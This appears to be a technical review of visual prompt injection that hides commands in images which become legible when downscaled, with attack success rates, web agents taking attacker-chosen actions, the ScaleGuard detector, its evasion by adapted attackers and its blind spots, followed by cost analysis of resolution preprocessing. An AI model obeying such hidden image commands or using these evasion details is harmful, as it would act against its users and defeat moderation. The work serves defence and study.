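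Zhao, Ji and colleagues (*Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*) put short commands into textured scenes such as foliage and woven fabric. Like the words in HC-Bench, the commands lie in the coarse structure of the picture. They paired 30 commands with 10 scenes to make 300 images, each 512 pixels square, and asked four models to describe every image and report any text. An attack counted as successful only if the model did not report the command at 512 pixels but reported it in a smaller copy.

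| Model | Success at 64 pixels (%) | Success at 128 pixels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.33 | 15.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.67 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 62.67 | 17.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.33 | 7.0 |
| Average | 58.75 | 17.68 |

The average fell further to 6.85% at 224 pixels and 5.60% at 336. Few services shrink an ordinary image to 64 pixels on their own, and Zhao and colleagues call that size a stress test. But 64 pixels is a normal setting for someone who uses zoom-out, and the extra resizing could reveal a command to the model that it would otherwise have missed.

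The success rule is based on what models report, and the team doesn't claim that the commands are invisible to people at full size. A preview would therefore help only if the user noticed the words, and someone looking at a detailed scene up close may well miss them.

A model can also read a command without obeying it. In another test, two agents worked on a web page that contained one of the images, some harmless controls and several controls that an attacker would want them to use.

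| Agent | Reported the command: baseline / new images (%) | Took a harmful action: baseline / new images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 37.33 / 67.67 | 2.33 / 4.00 |
| GPT-4o | 12.67 / 30.33 | 1.67 / 3.67 |

Each agent was tested on 300 cases, so 4.00% is 12 harmful actions and the baseline of 2.33% is 7. For GPT-4o, harmful actions rose from 5 to 11. These differences are small, and the team concludes that the images influenced the agents but did not reliably control them.

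The 4% figure is a poor guide to the risk of adding zoom-out to an agent. The page displayed each image at 512 pixels, and the agents had no separate 64-pixel copy, which might have made the commands much easier to read. On the other hand, the agents had instructions to look for hidden text, which most users wouldn't give.

### Why area averaging fails here

The team also tested ordinary image processing as a defence, using 100 images and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The attack success rate was 68% without any defence. It was 67% with area resampling, median filtering or a Gaussian blur, 69% with JPEG compression followed by area resampling, and 68% with random masking. None of these differences was statistically significant.

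Area resampling from 512 pixels to 64 on each side averages each 8 by 8 block into one pixel. A letter stays legible if its strokes are wide enough to darken whole blocks. Area resampling therefore removes patterns that exist only in a few sampled pixels, but it preserves a command written in such letters. A defender could remove the command by shrinking the image further, but this would also remove most of the remaining picture.

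### Comparing text at several sizes

The most useful sign of this attack is text that appears when the image gets smaller. Ordinary print becomes harder to read as it shrinks, so a command that is clear only in the smaller versions is suspicious. Zhao and colleagues based their detector, ScaleGuard, on this difference.

ScaleGuard has a model transcribe the text in the 512-pixel image and in nine smaller copies. The copies are made at three sizes (256, 128 and 64 pixels) with three kernels (area, bicubic and Lanczos, a wider kernel that keeps edges sharp). ScaleGuard rejects the image if similar text appears in enough of the small copies but not in the large one. One threshold sets how many copies must agree, and another sets how closely their transcripts must match. The team set both thresholds on 30 attack images and 30 clean ones, allowing at most 5% false alarms, and then tested the detector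 on other scenes.

| Attacker | Attack images | Succeeded without ScaleGuard | Succeeded with ScaleGuard | Clean images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware of ScaleGuard | 70 | 43 (61.4%) | 17 (24.3%) | 0 of 70 |
| Adapted to ScaleGuard once | 40 | 17 (42.5%) | 6 (15.0%) | 0 of 40 |

The detector stopped 26 of the 43 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. In a separate test, where the attacker had access to the detector, it stopped 11 of 17 such attacks. Without any defence, this attacker's images succeeded less often than those in the other test. Evading the detector may have made the commands harder to read, though the two tests used different sets of scenes.

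One round of adaptation is a mild test, since a determined attacker could keep revising images until they got past the defence. The results also depend on how strict the scoring program's rule is for counting a command as read. Under a stricter rule, ScaleGuard reduced successful attacks from 15.7% to 5.7%. It reduced successful adapted attacks from seven (17.5%) to three (7.5%), too few cases to be sure of an effect.

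The absence of false alarms in 70 clean images is encouraging, but the true rate could still be about 4%, or 40 wrongly rejected images per 1,000 clean uploads. The clean images were also matched to the attack scenes, so they are weak evidence of the false-alarm rate for screenshots, receipts or photographs of street signs.

ScaleGuard's rule gives no reason to reject a command that is readable at full size, because no text newly appears in the resized copies. The same could be true of hidden text if the model has been trained to read it in the original image. The detector might also miss an image-scaling attack made for one particular size and a narrow kernel, because none of the nine copies may match that combination. Each check takes ten readings of the image, and the team doesn't report how long they take.

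### Where a small view is safe to use

Shrinking an image doesn't reliably erase an instruction either. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) tested several defences against injected text, including halving an image's resolution and enlarging it again, and none brought the attack's success close to zero on all three models.

The harm a hidden instruction can cause depends on what the model can do after reading it. A moderator can send the small copy to a model that has no tools and may answer only "hidden text" or "no hidden text". If the picture contains a command to delete files, that model cannot carry it out. The most a hidden command could do is cause a wrong verdict, for example by telling the model to answer "no hidden text".

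Showing a downsampled image to an agent that manages someone's email is much riskier than showing it to a separate screening model, because resizing can reveal a hidden command that the agent might follow. Methods such as SMSP, which add shrunken copies to the original image, carry the same risk because the agent still receives the command. Passing the screening model's transcript to the agent would also deliver the command, this time as plain text. The screening model should instead return a fixed label, and ordinary software should decide whether to block the image.

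*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) recommends that once an agent has read untrusted input, the system should make it impossible for that input to trigger actions with harmful side effects. The security foundation OWASP gives similar advice in its 2026 list of risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). It tells designers to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit the agent's tools and permissions accordingly. These limits make the agent safer but less capable. For example, an agent that can't send email after reading an image can't forward a photographed receipt.

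## What does resolution-based preprocessing cost to run?

Sending the model a small copy of an image instead of the original saves money, but sending copies along with the original adds to the cost. At Anthropic's prices for Claude Haiku 5.5, checking one million square images, each 1,024 pixels wide, costs about $182 if the model sees only the originals and $46 if it sees only 64-pixel copies. Sending each original with three copies padded to full size costs $593. Paying people to review false alarms could cost far more than any of these.

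### A bill for one million images

Services charge one price for the tokens a model reads and a higher one for the tokens it writes. For *N* images,

cost = *N* × (*P*ᵢₙ × (*I* + *T*) + *P*ₒᵤₜ × *A*) / 1,000,000,

where *I* is the number of image tokens per upload, *T* the length of the instructions, *A* the length of the answer, and the two *P*s are prices per million tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Haiku 5.5, which the company suggests for high-volume work such as classification, at $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output. The table assumes 200 tokens of instructions and a 50-token answer, with no written reasoning.

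The two-stage system sends every original alone, then resends the flagged uploads, one in ten, with three views each. The second call includes the original, so the operator pays for that image twice. The total cost is *C*₁ + *f* × *C*₂, where *C*₁ is the cost of sending all the originals alone, *C*₂ is the cost of sending them all with views, and *f* is the share flagged.

| Images sent | Image tokens per upload | Cost per million uploads |
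|---|---|---|
| Original only | 1,369 | $182 |
| 64-pixel copy only | 9 | $46 |
| 64-pixel copy padded to 1,024 pixels | 1,369 | $182 |
| Original and one 64-pixel copy | 1,378 | $183 |
| Original and three padded views | 5,476 | $593 |
| Original and three unpadded views | 1,674 | $212 |
| Two-stage, 10% flagged | 1,917 on average | $241 |

The small copy cuts image tokens by 99% but the bill by only 75%, because the instructions and the answer cost the same as before. If the model wrote 500 tokens per image instead of 50, using the small copy would cut the bill by a third, from $407 to $271.

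Padding or enlarging the small copy back to full size saves nothing, because Anthropic charges by an image's width and height. A 64-pixel picture on a 1,024-pixel white canvas costs as much as the original. Without padding, the views at SMSP's three scales would need 305 tokens on Claude instead of 4,107. However, Tu and colleagues did not test unpadded views, so the cheaper version may work less well.

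The two-stage system costs less than adding views to every upload as long as it flags fewer than 69% of them, but deciding which to flag is difficult. Peng and colleagues found that a model that sees only the original usually misses hidden text, so it would have no reason to ask for views. Adding a 64-pixel copy to the first call costs about 90 cents per million uploads and might expose some of that text. A service could also flag uploads using other information, such as user reports.

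Every figure in the table would be 40 times higher with Claude Opus 5.5, which costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Anthropic halves its prices for batch jobs. Batch processing suits an overnight review of old uploads, but not a check that has to finish before a post appears.

Packing many uploads into one request avoids repeating the instructions, but Haiku's prices rise fivefold when a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens. If each upload has three padded views, only 18 uploads fit below that limit.

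### The same copy on other services

On Gemini, shrinking the image file saves no image tokens, but choosing a lower resolution setting does. According to Google's *Media resolution*, developers can choose this setting for each image in a request. An original at the default setting (1,120 tokens) and three views at the low setting (280 each) would take about 1,960 tokens, compared with 4,480 if all four used the default. The low setting should lose little detail from a 64-pixel copy, since it keeps far more pixels than the copy has.

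A small copy of an image is much cheaper to process on OpenAI's newer models, as it is on Claude. OpenAI estimates that one 1,024 × 1,024-pixel image costs $0.004916, or $4,916 per million images, excluding the cost of instructions and answers. At the same rate, a million 64 × 64-pixel images would cost about $20.

A low-detail setting does not always save tokens. On GPT-5.4, OpenAI allows up to 6,144 squares of 32 pixels at "low" but only 2,500 at "high", so an image 2,048 pixels on each side uses 4,916 tokens at low detail and 3,000 at high. OpenAI counts tokens differently for the older GPT-4o mini, where a 64-pixel copy at high detail uses 8,500. Comparing token counts from different services therefore requires multiplying them by each model's price.

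*Pixels for Programs?* (Bhalgami, 2026) compared how three providers count tokens when a user sends code as text or as images of that text. Across 675 pairs of requests, the images used 86.5% fewer tokens on Anthropic's models, 80.6% fewer on OpenAI's and 75.8% fewer on Gemini. But for a 20-line file, the Gemini images used about seven times as many tokens as the text, and they used fewer only at 200 lines. Gemini still shows an overall saving because long files contribute most of the tokens. When Bhalgami weighted every request equally, Gemini's images used 55% more tokens than text.

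Using more pages can lower the image token count. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, one page holding 800 lines used 2,322 image tokens, while two pages holding 1,200 lines used 516. Bhalgami repeated the requests and got the same counts but could not explain them. These tests did not measure whether the models read the code correctly, so they are evidence only about billing.

### What it costs to recover lost detail

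Restoring detail takes many more tokens because the token count grows with the square of the magnification. *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* describes an 11,236-pixel-wide drawing in which one target spans only 0.4 tokens per side when the whole drawing is sent in 2,500 tokens. Making that target 1.5 tokens wide means magnifying the drawing 3.75 times, which takes about 14 times as many tokens, or 35,000. The paper's recommended method splits the drawing into 20 pieces and uses 49,000 tokens, because the pieces overlap to avoid cutting through objects.

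Most questions concern only one part of a picture, so a model can often answer without magnifying all of it. In the two-step zoom that Vohra and Xu tested, the model first names the relevant region, then receives a crop of it from the original photo along with an overview. The two calls together used about 40% as many image tokens as sending up to nine tiles.

On Gemini, the two-step zoom scored 1.7 to 2.5 points higher than tiles, though the differences could be due to chance. One Gemini model returned no valid region for 13% of questions, so the program sent the whole photo for those.

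The table compares cheaper methods with sending tiles for every photo, using Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

| Method on Claude | Image tokens, compared with always tiling | Accuracy, compared with always tiling |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step zoom for every photo | about 40% | 0.2 to 2.5 points lower |
| Tiles only after an unsure reply | 62% to 70% | at most 1.4 points lower |
| Two-step zoom only after an unsure reply | 36% to 39% | less than 3 points lower |
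| Tiles for every photo the service shrinks | over 90% | 2.6 to 6.2 points lower |
| Size check for 8-pixel details | about half | about half the gain lost |

A response counts as unsure if the model replies that it cannot tell or gives a confidence below 70 out of 100. On the questions that Claude got right with tiles but wrong with the whole photo, 91% of Haiku's replies and 95% of Sonnet's were unsure.

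For the two Gemini models, the figures were 52% and 57%, so the program accepted many confident wrong answers without sending the tiles. Accuracy was 2.7 to 3.7 points lower than when every photo was tiled. A higher threshold might catch more of these errors, but the program would also send more tiles for photos that didn't need them.

A model's confidence is a poor trigger for finding hidden text, even on Claude. A model that detects only an ordinary street scene has no missing detail to report, and may answer with high confidence that the picture contains no text.

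Vohra and Xu's size check runs before the first call, which would avoid paying for a failed attempt. With a 16-pixel detail, however, it missed nearly all the benefit of tiles on Claude and Gemini, because its size threshold for objects was the size at which a model can read print.

Lowering the detail size to 8 pixels recovered about half the gain on Claude, but the two-step zoom did at least as well with fewer tokens. The size check worked better for OpenAI's models at their default setting, because it identified photos the service would reject. On average, it scored within a point of always tiling, but it still used 86% as many tokens.

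### Choosing a resolution for each task

Someone who runs the same task many times can choose its resolution in advance. Luo, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Aware Resolution Optimization for Visual Large Language Models*, found that the best resolution for a task was related to how complex its images are and how much the model's uncertainty varies when the resolution changes. They combined these measures in a formula that picks a resolution for the task, then fine-tuned a small part of the model so that it could accept images of that size.

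Choosing one resolution per task could avoid processing detail that the task doesn't need. But measuring the uncertainty requires running the model at several resolutions, and the fine-tuning requires access to the model's weights. A single resolution also works poorly for moderation, because large hidden words and fine print need different resolutions.

### Costs outside the token bill

Li and colleagues mention several drawbacks of zoom-out but don't measure them: the computing needed to process large images, the energy trade-offs of scaling, and the possibility that rare scripts need their own sizes. They also don't report how long it took to mark the answers by hand.

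**Delay.** The second call of a two-step zoom cannot start until the first finishes, so users may wait about twice as long. Sending several views in one call adds less delay, about a third in SMSP's tests. ScaleGuard's ten readings could run at the same time, but services limit how many tokens a customer may send per minute. In the bill above, adding three padded views gives each request 3.6 times as many tokens, so a customer already at that limit could check fewer than a third as many uploads.

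Tuning the image size by testing ten sizes on 1,000 pictures would cost less than a dollar on Haiku, provided that no size is larger than about 400 pixels. Producing the correct answers takes longer, since a person transcribing one picture per minute would need about 17 hours. A team that moderates both English and Chinese would need examples of each, because dense Chinese characters lose strokes at sizes where Latin letters are still legible.

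**Reviewing false alarms.** Liu and colleagues measured a 10.5% false-alarm rate for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. At that rate, a million harmless photographs would produce 105,000 false alarms. If a reviewer spends 10 seconds on each and earns $20 an hour, checking them would take 292 hours and cost about $5,800, more than 30 times the cost of sending the original photographs to Haiku. Haiku's false-alarm rate could be much lower or higher.

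Labour costs can therefore justify a more expensive model call. Adding three padded views to every upload costs $411 more on Haiku, and would pay for itself if it prevented about 7,400 false reports. On Opus it would cost about $16,400 more, nearly three times the cost of reviewing all 105,000 false reports. Nobody has measured whether SMSP's views reduce false alarms.

Changing models is a reason to retest, because it can alter both the image the model receives and what the user pays. Moving from an older Claude model to a current one raises the token count for a 2,000 by 1,500 photo from 1,564 to 3,888, because the newer model accepts the photo at full size. OpenAI's default setting has changed similarly. A 4,000 by 3,000 photo uses at most 3,000 tokens on GPT-5.4 and 14,100 on GPT-6 Astra. Shrinking large images to a fixed size before upload prevents these jumps.

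Running costs also change when providers change their prices. Google lists input for Gemini 3.6 Flash at $0.75 per million tokens until the end of 2026 and $1.50 from January 1, 2027. This would raise the cost of a million images at the default setting from $840 to $1,680.

Anthropic warns that a new image source or a different model can cause its servers to start resizing images again without notice. Developers can mark an image so that the service returns an error instead of shrinking it, but this setting does not alert them when a new model accepts larger images and the bill rises.

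Bhalgami advises recording which version of a service produced each measurement and repeating the measurements when the service changes. A moderation team would therefore keep a fixed set of hidden-text, fine-print and harmless images, and test both the originals and the small copies. If it tested only the small copies, it would not notice if a new model, like the one Peng and colleagues trained, read the originals better.
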